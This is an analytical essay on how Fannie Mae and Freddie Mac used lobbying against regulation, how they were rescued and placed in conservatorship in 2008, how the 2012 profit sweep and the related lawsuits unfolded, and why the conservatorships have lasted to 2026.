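In 1988 a White House commission recommended ending all federal benefits for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress was more cautious, but by 1991 many members worried about the risk to taxpayers from two companies with $800 billion in combined assets, according to the Heritage Foundation's *H.R. 2900*, which is about the bill that led to the 1992 law. Stanton worked with two members of the House Ways and Means Committee, the Democrat J.J. Pickle and the Republican Bill Gradison, to strengthen federal supervision.

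Fannie Mae had more to offer Congress than an ordinary company did. In 1991 Johnson promised $10 billion for lending to low-income people, and the new partnership offices gave the company allies in members' districts. Leach tried to raise the capital requirements and lost badly.

Koppell (2001), in *Hybrid Organizations and the Alignment of Interests*, used the writing of this law as a case study and concluded that the features that set GSEs apart from both agencies and private companies gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac unique political resources. Fannie Mae could hire lobbyists to fight the administration, which a federal agency cannot do, and could present its profits as a public purpose, which a private lender cannot easily do. OFHEO later summed up the company's message as whatever was good for Fannie Mae was good for housing and the nation.

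Koppell's other main finding was that the companies could manipulate how interest groups lined up around them. The 1992 bill gave them plenty of opportunity, because some reformers wanted the companies to hold more capital and others wanted them to lend more to poorer families. These aims can conflict, since extra capital makes each loan more expensive. A company that supports the housing groups' cause may therefore gain their help against stricter safety rules. The final law fit this pattern, with new housing goals, low capital minimums and a safety regulator whose budget Congress had to approve each year.

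OFHEO called the weak provisions a key victory for Fannie Mae's managers and said the provisions let the companies expand their portfolios unimpeded from 1993. Stanton argues that the government had more control over the companies when it first chartered them, in 1968 and 1970, than when their accounting problems emerged in 2003 and 2004. By his account, the companies had spent the years before 1992 getting rid of controls they disliked.

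None of these sources is neutral. Stanton had worked for the losing side, Koppell was on OFHEO's staff from 1993 to 1995, and OFHEO was explaining its own weakness. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. The law gave them a dedicated safety regulator, which Fannie Mae then resisted for a decade. But Fannie Mae's managers shared their critics' view of its power. In a November 2004 memo, Daniel Mudd, then chief operating officer, described the "old political reality" as one in which "we always won, we took no prisoners".

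### The defeat of the 2005 reform bill

Stanton lists eleven major bills on the companies' regulation between 2000 and 2008, of which only the last became law. The most serious earlier attempt was a bill by Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator from Nebraska, which would have created a stronger regulator and cut the companies' portfolios. The Senate Banking Committee approved it on 28 July 2005, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The House passed its own version in October.

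Shortly after the committee vote, Freddie Mac began paying DCI, a Republican consulting firm, to kill Hagel's bill. Lawrence Journal-World's *Mortgage firm arranged for stealth campaign* puts the cost at $2 million. Over about a year, the campaign targeted 17 Republican senators in 13 states. Prominent constituents and campaign donors told the senators the bill might harm the housing boom, and others made the same case in newspapers and on radio and television.

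The senators did not know that Freddie Mac was paying for this. Inside the company, the few dozen people who knew called it "the stealth lobbying campaign". DCI filed no lobbying reports on the contract, according to PR Watch's *Freddie Mac Interrogates Itself*. Freddie Mac later said it had hired the firm for "public affairs support at the state and local level", and DCI said it had obeyed the law.

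During the campaign, Hagel and 25 other Republican senators wrote to their leader, Bill Frist, asking for a vote on the bill. Frist never held one, and the bill died at the end of 2006. The list of signatures allows a rough test of the campaign.

| Republican senators | Signed the letter | Did not sign | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by DCI | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Not targeted | 18 | 20 | 47% |

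DCI presumably targeted senators it thought it could move, rather than choosing at random, and its list changed during the year, so these figures may not mean that the campaign had little effect. Three of the targets who signed had already voted for the bill in committee, so they may have been more favourable than average to begin with. Mitch McConnell, one of the nine who did not sign, was a party leader, and his office said that leaders do not sign letters to the leader.

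Democratic opposition was probably the larger obstacle. Republicans held 55 Senate seats, and ending debate takes 60 votes, so even a united party would have needed five Democrats. In the Congressional Record (2010), a Republican senator was still complaining that "the other side" had blocked reform. Freddie Mac's spending also fits this explanation. In 2006 it told 17 of its outside firms and consultants to concentrate on Republicans and only four on Democrats, most of whom already opposed the bill. The campaign may have mattered because it kept Republicans divided, giving Frist a good reason not to spend time on a vote he expected to lose.

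### Did the companies buy influence, or did Congress already agree?

Members of Congress had their own reasons to protect Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Homeownership was popular, and the companies made mortgages slightly cheaper in every district without requiring Congress to vote to spend public money. Legislators who wanted cheaper mortgages for their constituents would have supported the companies even without lobbying.

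Other industries also spent heavily, and spending did not guarantee success. Sallie Mae, the student loan enterprise, dominated its market and was politically strong, but in 1993 Congress created a federal lending programme to compete with it and imposed a fee that largely cancelled its funding advantage.

Spending totals cannot show how much influence a company had, because companies spend more when they are in trouble. Freddie Mac's lobbying spending rose 44 per cent between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, when its accounting scandal broke. Anyone who compared only spending and results might conclude that lobbying made things worse. Donors also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

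Stanton notes that many of Freddie Mac's fundraisers involved Michael Oxley, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. But Oxley wrote the bill for stricter oversight that the House passed in 2005, and he was calling for a tough new regulator the next year, as Inman (2006) reports. The fundraisers plainly did not stop him from pushing for reform. They may have led him to write a milder bill, but nobody has shown that they did.

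Documents that connect a company's request to an official's action are better evidence of influence. In 2004, Kit Bond, a Republican senator from Missouri, made two of the requests for HUD's inspector general to investigate OFHEO. CFO (2006) describes him as doing Fannie Mae's bidding, and OFHEO traced the second request to the company's lobbyists. The request had no obvious benefit for Missouri's home buyers.

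The companies probably had the most influence over details that few voters noticed, such as OFHEO's budget and the exact capital percentages. Congress would have favoured cheap mortgages even without their influence, but that preference doesn't explain these details well, because a legislator who wants cheap mortgages can still let the regulator hire enough accountants.

### What a charter can restrict

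The simplest remedy is to ban lobbying, as FHFA did when it took control of the companies. *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart at News Conference Announcing Conservatorship* (2008) announced that all political activities would stop immediately and that the agency would review the companies' charitable work. Layton explains that executives could not meet elected officials without FHFA's permission, and that FHFA staff attended any meetings to make sure no lobbying took place. The agency also banned campaign contributions. Fannie Mae, which according to Inside Mortgage Finance had run its charity through a foundation and then through an in-house division, ended all its grants in September 2013.

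FHFA could impose the ban easily because, as conservator, it ran the companies. The ban therefore offers little guidance on how to restrain a healthy, privately managed company, and it would not bind the companies after they left conservatorship.

Jim DeMint, a Republican senator from South Carolina, had tried to add a lobbying ban to the July 2008 rescue law. He threatened to delay the bill for several days unless he could propose the ban as an amendment, according to Roll Call's *DeMint Threatens to Hold Up Housing Bill* (2008). He argued in CBS News that if taxpayers were going to buy shares in the companies, the companies should follow the same rules as other federal bodies. The staff of Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, responded by warning business lobbyists that the amendment could delay the bill. Congress passed the law without the ban.

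Banning a private company from lobbying would also face a serious constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The Washington Examiner's *The Harry Reid protection racket* supported DeMint. It accepted that such a ban would ordinarily be suspect but argued that the companies' special privileges made them different.

That argument has some support in case law. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress does not have to subsidise lobbying. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it held that the government may not use its funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A GSE's privileges support its whole business, so it is hard to say which part of its speech the government is paying for. A drafter should not rely on a court upholding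 a complete ban.

Limits on campaign money are safer. Federal law already bans corporations from contributing directly to federal candidates. It also bans companies chartered by Congress from raising or spending money to influence state or local elections, according to the FEC's *MUR 5390* (2006). The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United* has probably narrowed that second ban, because it protects corporations' independent spending on elections. But a charter could still forbid contributions and the use of company staff to organise fundraisers.

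Disclosure restricts speech least, and the two companies' history suggests where it would help. Journalists could trace the Fannie Mae Foundation's grants because the law required the foundation to publish them. Freddie Mac's payments to DCI stayed hidden for about three years because no such rule covered them. A charter could require the company to publish every payment to lobbyists, consultants, advocacy groups and charities, along with any request it makes to a legislator about its regulator. Ideally, the same rule would apply to its rivals' campaigns, since one such campaign, FM Policy Focus, refused to name its members. Disclosure has limits, though, since the companies' lobbying totals were public for years and Congress still did not pass a reform bill until 2008.

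Charitable spending needs a separate rule, because grants can win the company political allies even if no one mentions legislation. A levy like the one that pays for the Housing Trust Fund would avoid this problem, because the company could not choose recipients for their political usefulness. The fund's managers might know less than the company about which projects work, but they could ask the company for technical advice.

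Specialised congressional committees wrote the GSEs' charters, and a company can concentrate its attention on their members. Stanton also suggests giving the tax-writing committees, which have more reason to worry about the public debt, a share of the oversight. This would make bad changes harder to pass, though it could also slow down good ones.

A charter that expires unless Congress renews it would change the politics most. Under a permanent charter, the company can avoid reform by blocking new legislation. In 2005 and 2006, its allies only had to prevent a vote in the Senate. If the charter had been about to expire, the company would have needed a new law, and 41 senators could have blocked any bill that didn't include a stronger regulator. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, had twenty-year charters. Stanton recommends ten-year charters for any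 surviving GSE.

An expiry date also gives the company a reason to lobby harder as the date approaches, and to become so important that Congress would not dare let it close. Investors may doubt that the government would let the charter lapse while the company still guarantees trillions of dollars of mortgages. LAist reports that a 2010 amendment proposed by Senate Republicans, which would have let the two charters expire, failed. An expiry date is therefore much more believable if the charter also limits the company's size and sets out in advance who will manage its existing guarantees.

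## Preparing for failure: the rescue of 2008

When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran short of capital in 2008, the government had no tested way to close either of them. Richard Carnell, a former Treasury official, had concluded in 2005 that no adequate law existed for handling such a failure. An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court, which decides how much each creditor loses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are exempt from the bankruptcy code because they count as federal instrumentalities, as Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. OFHEO could appoint a conservator, but the 1992 law provided no money for one and no way to divide losses among shareholders and creditors.

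The company in the earlier example had debts of $1,000 billion and assets of $940 billion. A conservator can replace the managers and keep the business open, but the $60 billion gap remains until profits fill it or somebody else pays. In the early 1980s Fannie Mae's supervisors had simply waited for profits to return.

Officials at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury wanted the regulator to be able to appoint a receiver, because the threat of losses would restore some market discipline. Many legislators feared that this would also make mortgages more expensive, and both sides were probably right.

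### Relaxing the limits while losses grew

In August 2007 investors almost stopped buying new mortgage securities that lacked a guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal agency. The gap between jumbo and conforming mortgage rates widened from about 0.25 percentage points to a full point. Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's chief executive, asked OFHEO to relax the limit it had put on the company's portfolio after the accounting scandal.

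Mudd argued that the charter obliged Fannie Mae to support the market, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. His colleagues also saw a chance to make money, because rivals had dropped out and prices had fallen. OFHEO's director, James Lockhart, refused at first and then allowed a small increase in September.

The two companies lost a combined $8.7 billion in the second half of 2007. They raised $13.9 billion by selling preferred stock, but the government kept asking more of them. In February 2008 Congress raised the conforming loan limit to as much as $729,750 in expensive areas, and OFHEO announced that it would lift the portfolio limits. In March OFHEO cut the capital surcharge.

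The companies were supposed to raise new capital in return for OFHEO lowering the surcharge. During the talks, Mudd emailed a colleague that it was "a time game" in which the government might come to need Fannie Mae more before the company ran short of capital. Lockhart wrote that it seemed "perverse" to let the companies take on more mortgage risk for each dollar of capital. He still announced the deal, although the companies had promised only to begin raising capital.

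Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion in May, but Freddie Mac raised nothing. Its chief executive, Richard Syron, said in August that selling shares at such low prices would hurt existing shareholders, though Lockhart suspected Syron was worried about lawsuits.

OFHEO gave up the protection of the limits before the new capital arrived. There was a serious case for relaxing them, because if the two companies had stopped buying mortgages, house prices would probably have fallen faster and increased the losses on loans they had already guaranteed. In the year to June 2008 the companies added more than $600 billion of mortgage exposure, and they ended it with $54 billion of capital behind about $5.5 trillion of assets and guarantees.

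### The July law and the August review

On 7 July 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers suggested in a report that the companies might need a great deal of new capital, and their shares fell by about half in two weeks. OFHEO declared on 10 July that both had adequate capital. Three days later Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed that Congress let the Treasury invest unlimited sums in them until the end of 2009.

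Paulson told senators that if people know you have a "bazooka", you may not have to use it. Jester, Kabaker and colleagues (2018), who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, write in *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* that he did not request a specific amount because doing so might have wrongly implied that the Treasury knew how large the companies' losses were.

President Bush signed the plan into law on 30 July, along with the new powers for FHFA described earlier. The companies still had enough allies in Congress to secure a clause requiring their consent to any Treasury investment.

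The Treasury's authority to provide unlimited support did not work as Paulson had hoped. It might reassure creditors, but it gave nobody a reason to buy new shares, because the government might wipe out shareholders if it invested. Both companies soon reported that they could not raise capital without the Treasury's help.

In August the Treasury brought in bank examiners, led by a group from the Federal Reserve, to estimate the companies' losses. They put the combined figure at $60 billion to $70 billion, more than all the capital the companies reported. Much of that capital consisted of deferred tax assets, which are past losses and other deductions that can lower a company's future tax bills. These assets are worth little to a company unlikely to earn profits soon, and bank regulators limit how much of them a bank may count toward its capital.

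| 30 June 2008 | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capital | $41.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Deferred tax assets | $20.6 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Capital without them | $20.6 billion | –$5.5 billion |

On 25 August the Treasury learned that FHFA's examiners had just written to both companies confirming that they had more capital than the law required. The letters were correct, because the legal test was based on past accounts and counted the tax assets as capital. FHFA's staff suggested citing unsafe business practices as grounds for a takeover instead. The Treasury team thought this would be like imposing capital punishment for "a bunch of speeding fines".

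The bank examiners then took FHFA's staff through their loss forecasts, and the staff changed their assessment. FHFA later used its discretion to classify both companies as undercapitalised as of 30 June.

By then the companies were also having trouble borrowing. In his Senate testimony, *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Lockhart (2008) said that central banks had stopped buying the companies' securities and begun to sell them. The companies could not issue debt with maturities longer than three years, and $89 billion of their long-term debt was due in the second half of 2008. Foreign central banks and other official bodies held nearly $1 trillion of the two companies' securities and related securities, so a default would have had diplomatic consequences.

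The boards consented to conservatorship on 6 September, and Lockhart and Paulson announced it the next day. The consent was not entirely free. Jester and colleagues write that the Treasury wanted a case strong enough to leave the companies no choice.

### What the Treasury received for its money

FHFA, as conservator, signed the Treasury support agreements on the companies' behalf. Each company got the same terms.

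| Term | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Commitment | If a company's debts exceeded its assets, the Treasury would pay in the difference, up to $100 billion per company |
| Senior preferred stock | The Treasury received $1 billion of this stock from each company at the outset, and more for every dollar it paid in |
| Dividend | 10 per cent a year on the senior preferred stock |
| Warrants | The Treasury could buy 79.9 per cent of the common stock for almost nothing |
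| Commitment fee | A quarterly charge for keeping the money available, at a rate to be agreed later |
| Restrictions | The company needed the Treasury's approval to issue or buy back shares, pay other dividends, merge, leave conservatorship except for receivership, or raise its debt above 110 per cent of the June 2008 level |

The agreements also required the companies to shrink their portfolios. The Treasury raised its commitment limit to $200 billion per company in February 2009. In December 2009, the month its authority to invest ran out, it removed the limit through 2012.

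The Treasury's senior preferred stock ranked ahead of the companies' other shares but behind their debts. The Treasury limited its warrants to 79.9 per cent of each company's common stock because a larger stake could have forced the government to put the companies' assets and debts on its own balance sheet.

The dividend could force a company to draw money from the Treasury just to pay the Treasury. Suppose a company has drawn $100 billion and breaks even before paying its $10 billion dividend. Because it hasn't earned that money, paying the dividend pushes its debts above its assets. It then draws another $10 billion to cover the shortfall, which raises the next year's dividend to $11 billion. After ten such years, its total draws would reach $259 billion, even if it lost nothing on mortgages during that time.

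From 2008 to 2011, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew $187.5 billion from the Treasury and paid it $36 billion in dividends, so the net transfer to the companies was about $151 billion.

The Treasury also supported the wider mortgage market. It bought $225 billion of the companies' mortgage-backed securities, which it sold in 2011 and 2012, and offered the companies short-term loans that they never used.

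### Who was protected and who lost

| Group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Holders of ordinary bonds and mortgage-backed securities | Paid in full |
| Holders of $13.5 billion of subordinated debt | Paid in full |
| Holders of existing preferred stock, $35.8 billion on the books | Dividends stopped, and the stock lost most of its value |
| Common shareholders | Dividends stopped, and the price fell below $1 from about $60 a year earlier |
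| Chief executives | Lost their jobs and received no golden parachutes |
| Other staff | Mostly kept their jobs, with incentives to stay |

Subordinated debt pays a higher rate because its holders are supposed to lose money before ordinary bondholders do. The companies had issued it to strengthen market discipline. The extra interest investors demanded on it rose from less than one percentage point in late June 2008 to as much as five by late August, which was a warning of sorts, but it came too late to change how the companies behaved.

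The wording of the contracts spared the holders of the subordinated debt any loss. Jester and colleagues wanted the Treasury's investment to rank ahead of that debt, but found that this would have put the companies in default on their ordinary bonds. To protect about $1.6 trillion of ordinary debt, the Treasury had to protect the subordinated debt too.

Investors who had supplied fresh capital fared much worse. They had bought $13.9 billion of preferred stock in late 2007, at OFHEO's urging, and lost most of their money in less than a year. Several community banks that held preferred stock ran into financial trouble. These losses were consistent with the rules, since preferred stock is meant to absorb losses before debt does, but they would still make a careful investor reluctant to answer a regulator's next appeal for capital.

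### Was the rescue free?

By the end of 2014 the companies had paid the Treasury $225.5 billion, $38 billion more than they had drawn. The surplus was $58 billion by 2017, according to Lucas's figures, given earlier. Later draws raised the Treasury's total investment to $191 billion, according to Jester and colleagues.

Frame and colleagues dispute the common conclusion that taxpayers made a profit, mainly because the Treasury took an enormous risk in 2008 and any private investor would have charged heavily for it. Suppose there were two equally likely futures at the time of the takeover (all the numbers are invented). If house prices steadied, the Treasury would pay in $190 billion and get back $250 billion, a gain of $60 billion. If they kept falling, it would pay in $400 billion and get back $200 billion, a loss of $200 billion. On average the Treasury would lose $70 billion, even though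 the investment would look profitable to anyone who considered only the first future.

Officials at the time could not know how the rescue would turn out. As late as 2010, CBO expected taxpayers to bear most of the losses on the companies' existing business.

The return also depends on how long the Treasury waited for its money. If the average dollar was outstanding for about three years, the payments up to 2014 amount to roughly 6 per cent a year, well below the 10 per cent dividend. This estimate excludes the preferred stock and warrants, which the Treasury still held.

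The companies' later profits also depended partly on government support. They could borrow cheaply because the Treasury backed them, and they never paid the commitment fee, which the Treasury waived each quarter until suspending it in 2012. A fee that reflected the risk would have significantly reduced their earnings.

The rescue may still have been a good decision. On the first trading day after the announcement, the gap between Fannie Mae's five-year borrowing rate and the Treasury's narrowed by about 0.3 percentage points. Conforming mortgage rates fell by about 0.4 points within a week. Rates rose again after Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and came down only after the Federal Reserve announced in November that it would buy up to $600 billion of debt and mortgage securities from the companies and other federally backed issuers. But the Federal Reserve would probably not have bought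 these assets from insolvent companies that had no government support.

### Conservatorship or receivership

Frame and colleagues judge the rescue against five aims. They think it kept mortgage lending going, protected the main creditors and largely wiped out the shareholders, although in their view it should also have imposed losses on subordinated debt. They are less satisfied with how it met the fourth aim, running the companies for the benefit of the whole economy. FHFA saw its main duty as conserving the companies' assets. It refused to let them join a Treasury programme that reduced the debts of homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth, because it feared that others would default to qualify. The fifth aim, lasting reform, had not been achieved by 2015.

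The alternative was receivership. Suppose a company has $900 billion of ordinary debt, $10 billion of subordinated debt, $20 billion of preferred stock and $10 billion of common stock, and its assets turn out to be worth $890 billion, $50 billion less than the $940 billion on its books. A receiver would move the sound assets to a new "bridge" company and allocate the loss in order of seniority, starting with the most junior claims. Common shareholders would lose $10 billion, then preferred shareholders $20 billion, then subordinated creditors $10 billion. Ordinary bondholders would bear the last $10 billion, about one per cent of what they were owed, unless the government covered it.

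Receivership therefore did not have to mean a default on ordinary bonds. The Treasury could have used its new authority to protect those bondholders and put capital into the bridge company. In this example, conservatorship costs the government $20 billion and receivership $10 billion, before any new capital, and the subordinated debt accounts for the whole difference. The companies' actual subordinated debt was $13.5 billion, which was small compared with the $187.5 billion they drew.

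The more important difference was the deadline. Under the 2008 law, FHFA would have had to sell a bridge company within two years, with an extension of up to three more, whereas conservatorship had no time limit. Supporters of conservatorship wrongly expected that a temporary arrangement would force Congress to decide what should replace the companies.

But receivership had serious practical problems. The receiver would have had one business day to decide which derivatives contracts to keep, and the other parties might then have cancelled theirs. FHFA's small staff had never run a receivership, and the agency could not expect the companies to help prepare one in secret while they insisted they were healthy. Nobody knew how far house prices would fall, so a bridge company might also have failed.

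Frame and colleagues conclude that conservatorship was the better choice once the Treasury had money to invest, and that receivership would have been better without that money. That seems right for the first weekend of September 2008. The case for staying with conservatorship after the panic is much less clear, since FHFA could still have moved to receivership later.

### Were the terms too harsh?

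Some critics think the government treated the companies unfairly. Krimminger and Calabria (2015) argue in *The Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* that FHFA broke the 2008 law and departed from established insolvency principles. Congress had copied much of that law from the rules for failed banks, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had applied to more than a thousand banks and thrifts.

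The terms were tougher than those for banks. In October 2008 the Treasury offered to invest in banks at a dividend of 5 per cent for five years and 9 per cent after that, according to the law firm Willkie (2008). But the banks' programme was for institutions that the government considered viable, whereas Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not have raised money from anyone else.

The critics also have reason to complain about the procedure. FHFA's examiners approved the companies' capital in August and reversed themselves within two weeks, after the Treasury had begun planning a takeover. This is fairly clear from the account by Jester and colleagues, who were on the Treasury's side.

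It therefore matters whether the companies were really insolvent. They reported losses of $266 billion from 2008 to 2011, but $36 billion of this was dividends to the Treasury. Some of the rest reflected cautious accounting that was later reversed. In 2013, after returning to profit, the companies restored the value of their deferred tax assets, and Fannie Mae reported a record quarterly profit of $58.7 billion and Freddie Mac a record $30.4 billion.

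Even after subtracting the dividends and both of those profits in full, losses were still about $141 billion, more than two and a half times the capital the companies had in June 2008. Guarantees on single-family mortgages alone lost about $215 billion, three times the bank examiners' estimate of total losses. Shareholders would very probably have lost their money without a rescue, so the original terms took little that they would otherwise have kept. Their complaint about the 2012 profit agreement is a separate matter.

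### Clauses to write before the company grows

Paulson described his position in July 2008 as a "catch-22". Asking Congress for emergency powers might confirm investors' fears, and if Congress refused, the market might collapse. A legislature that writes the powers into the original charter avoids this problem because investors won't see them as a sign of new trouble.

The charter should let the regulator appoint a receiver and create a bridge company, and it should fund both. It should also require the company to keep a current plan for its own closure and the regulator to rehearse that plan with its staff. FHFA eventually moved in this direction. In May 2021 Calabria, by then its director, was defending bank-like resolution plans for the two companies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA's Calabria Defends Bank-Like Resolution Plans for Fannie, Freddie* (2021).

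The company's contracts need as much attention as its charter. Subordinated debt should take losses, or turn into shares, without putting the company in default on its other bonds. Derivatives contracts should give a receiver more than one day to act. These terms are easy to include in new contracts but almost impossible to add to a trillion dollars of old ones.

The test for a takeover should exclude deferred tax assets and include forecast losses, rather than depend on out-of-date accounts. An outside examiner should check the forecast. Forecasts can be badly wrong, as the August 2008 estimate was, so the regulator needs to act while some capital is left. Shareholders could challenge the takeover afterwards and seek compensation, but a lawsuit should not delay it.

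If the company must expand in a crisis, the regulator should relax its limits only after the company has raised new capital. In March 2008, OFHEO relaxed Freddie Mac's limits in return for a promise to raise capital, but Freddie Mac never raised it.

The charter should also specify where any government investment ranks, what fee the company pays for the commitment, and what dividend it owes. Until the company earns enough to pay the dividend in cash, it should pay in additional stock. Paying in stock still increases what the company owes the government, but does not use up a limited commitment or make the company's losses look larger. The company should not be able to veto the investment.

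Writing down detailed terms for a rescue will make creditors more confident that one is coming. The charter can reduce this problem by stating which creditors lose money before the government pays anything, and by keeping the company small enough for that threat to be credible. The charter also needs a date by which the government must sell the company, close it or take it over permanently.

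## Ending the arrangement: conservatorship since 2008 and the exit of Sallie Mae

The 2008 agreements set no date for ending federal control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson and Lockhart presented conservatorship as a temporary measure that would give Congress time to choose a replacement. Eighteen years later, FHFA still runs both companies, and Michel (2026) points out in *Never Truly Private* that they have a larger share of the mortgage market than before.

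Nobody decided at the outset that the conservatorships should last this long. At each stage, the people who could have ended them had some reason to wait, and from 2012 their reasons were partly financial.

### The 2012 profit sweep

On 17 August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed dividend, 10 per cent a year of what each company had drawn, with a variable one, which critics call the net worth sweep. From January 2013 each company paid every quarter:

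dividend = net worth − permitted reserve (or nothing, if net worth was below the reserve)

The reserve started at $3 billion per company and was to shrink to zero by 2018. The comparison of the two formulas below ignores this small reserve and assumes that a company has drawn $100 billion and has no capital.

| Profit for the year | Under the 10 per cent dividend | Under the sweep |
|---|---|---|
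| $4 billion | Pays $10 billion, and draws $6 billion from the Treasury to do it | Pays $4 billion |
| $10 billion | Pays $10 billion | Pays $10 billion |
| $50 billion | Pays $10 billion and keeps $40 billion | Pays $50 billion |

The government's defence focused on years like the one in the first row. FHFA argued that a fixed dividend could have made people doubt whether the Treasury's commitment was large enough, because the companies kept borrowing from the Treasury to pay it dividends. The worry had some basis, since unlimited support was about to end. A draft memo in the U.S. Treasury's *Newly Unsealed Mortgage Documents* sets out the cap that would replace it. Fannie Mae would have about $118 billion of support left after 2012, which would have lasted about seven years if the company had earned nothing and used the money only to pay dividends.

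By mid-2012 the companies had begun to earn enough to cover their dividends to the Treasury. Mortgage News Daily's *Treasury, FHFA Take Steps to "Responsibly Wind Down" GSEs* gives Fannie Mae's profit for the first half of 2012 as $7.8 billion, and Freddie Mac's for the second quarter as $3 billion. Based on the draws in the Treasury memo, their dividends for those periods were about $5.6 billion and $1.8 billion. Under the original agreements, a company could also skip the cash payment in a bad year and add the dividend to what it owed, at a higher rate of 12 per cent.

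The Treasury also wanted to ensure that "every dollar of earnings each firm generates is used to benefit taxpayers", according to the announcement reproduced in *The US Treasury Takes Steps to Expedite Wind Down* (Wei, 2012). This reason explains the terms better. The Treasury had promised in 2011 to wind the companies down without letting them rebuild capital and return in their old form. A cap on the dividend in weak years would have stopped the circular borrowing, but the Treasury also had to take the profits in good years to keep that promise.

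From 2012 to 2014 the companies paid the Treasury about $190 billion, partly because of the one-off tax gains of 2013. The old dividend would have cost them at most $57 billion over those three years. If the other $130 billion or so had counted as repayment, it would have covered about 70 per cent of what they had drawn. But under the agreements it all counted as dividends, so the Treasury's claim did not shrink.

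### What the shareholders won in court

Shareholders argued that the 2008 law requires a conservator to preserve a company's assets, and that handing over every profit does the opposite. All nine justices rejected this claim in Collins v. Yellen (2021), the case that also ended the FHFA director's protection from dismissal. The law lets FHFA act in its own interests as well as the company's, and the Court read this to include the public's interests. FHFA could reasonably have concluded that the sweep protected the Treasury's commitment and therefore the mortgage market. The sweep was therefore within FHFA's powers as conservator, and courts may not restrain the use of those powers.

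Shareholders did better with a contract claim. Shares are a kind of contract, and under state law every contract includes an implied promise to deal fairly. The first trial ended in 2022 with a hung jury. In August 2023 a second federal jury in Washington found that FHFA had broken the promise of fair dealing by agreeing to the sweep, and awarded shareholders $612.4 million.

These results are compatible, because FHFA can have the power to make an agreement and still owe damages for how it treated shareholders. The damages were less than half of one per cent of the extra $130 billion. The shareholders had measured their loss by the fall in share prices when the government announced the sweep, and the shares were already very cheap. The Treasury, which had received the money, was not a defendant at the trial.

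The shareholders had a better case against the sweep than against the original rescue terms, because by August 2012 the companies could pay what they owed. The government's best reply is that the companies had never paid the commitment fee for its backing. But the Treasury and FHFA never set that fee, so nobody can say how much of the sweep was a fair price for that backing.

### Letting the companies keep their earnings

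The sweep left the companies with almost no reserve, so when Congress cut the corporate tax rate at the end of 2017 and their deferred tax assets lost value, they had to draw on the Treasury again. The Treasury restored the $3 billion reserves in December 2017. In September 2019 it raised them to $25 billion for Fannie Mae and $20 billion for Freddie Mac, and in January 2021 it agreed to let the companies keep all their earnings until they met the new capital rule.

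In return, the Treasury's senior preferred claim grew by a dollar for every dollar the companies kept. Keeping the money made them safer without making their other shareholders richer. It also meant that how much capital they still need depends on what happens to the Treasury's claim. The first and last figures below come from Penn IUR (2025), a summary of a closed discussion among housing finance specialists, and the middle one comes from *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put* (Kaufman, 2026).

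| What happens to the Treasury's claim | Capital shortfall | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury cancels it | $180 billion | End of 2024 |
| It stays, and $192 billion of senior preferred stock does not count as capital | $328 billion | November 2026 |
| The companies pay it off in full, at $341 billion | $520 billion | End of 2024 |

The companies' combined net worth rose from $155 billion at the end of 2024 to $179 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. At about $24 billion a year, closing the middle gap would take almost fourteen years.

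### Why neither Congress nor a President ended it

The sweep was supposed to leave the companies' future to Congress, since without capital they could not exit conservatorship by themselves. In 2014 the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 9 for a bipartisan bill to replace both companies. Private investors would have absorbed losses of up to 10 per cent, and a new federal insurer would have covered the rest for a fee. Some Democrats thought the bill did too little for poorer borrowers, and some Republicans opposed any federal guarantee. The bill never reached the Senate floor, and neither did a House bill that would have removed the guarantee from most mortgages.

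The Treasury and FHFA can release the companies from conservatorship without a new law, but each new administration has been able to change course. Mark Calabria, FHFA's director from 2019, wanted the companies to build capital and leave conservatorship. He was dismissed in June 2021. In *What's Next for Fannie and Freddie?*, Fears (2021) expected Calabria's replacement, Sandra Thompson, to have a significant impact on the agency.

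Treasury income explains the delay well up to 2019 but poorly since then, because the companies have been keeping their profits. Fear of higher mortgage rates better explains the later years. If investors doubted the Treasury's support after a release, they would want higher yields on mortgage-backed securities, and borrowers would pay more. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $300,000 loan costs about $750 a year. Jim Parrott, a former White House housing adviser quoted by Fortune (2024), doubted that a President would want to tell homeowners he was about to "crank the mortgage rate back up".

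The rise would come quickly and voters would know whom to blame, while a release might prevent a bailout decades later under a different President. Waiting also became easier because conservatorship worked fairly well. The companies stopped lobbying and shrank their portfolios. Cornelissen (2026) told a House committee that they had also passed a significant share of their credit risk to private investors.

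### The share-sale plans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a share sale that would value the companies at up to $500 billion and raise about $30 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026). One version would have put both companies under a holding company called the Great American Mortgage Corporation. That November, FHFA director Bill Pulte said that the two would probably stay in conservatorship and that the President was considering a "limited" offering (RISMedia, 2025).

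A $30 billion sale would have filled less than a tenth of the $328 billion gap. If the Treasury had sold its own shares, the money would have gone to the government and added no capital. A critic in Fortune (2025) complained that the administration had suggested a sale by the second quarter of 2026 but had given few policy details.

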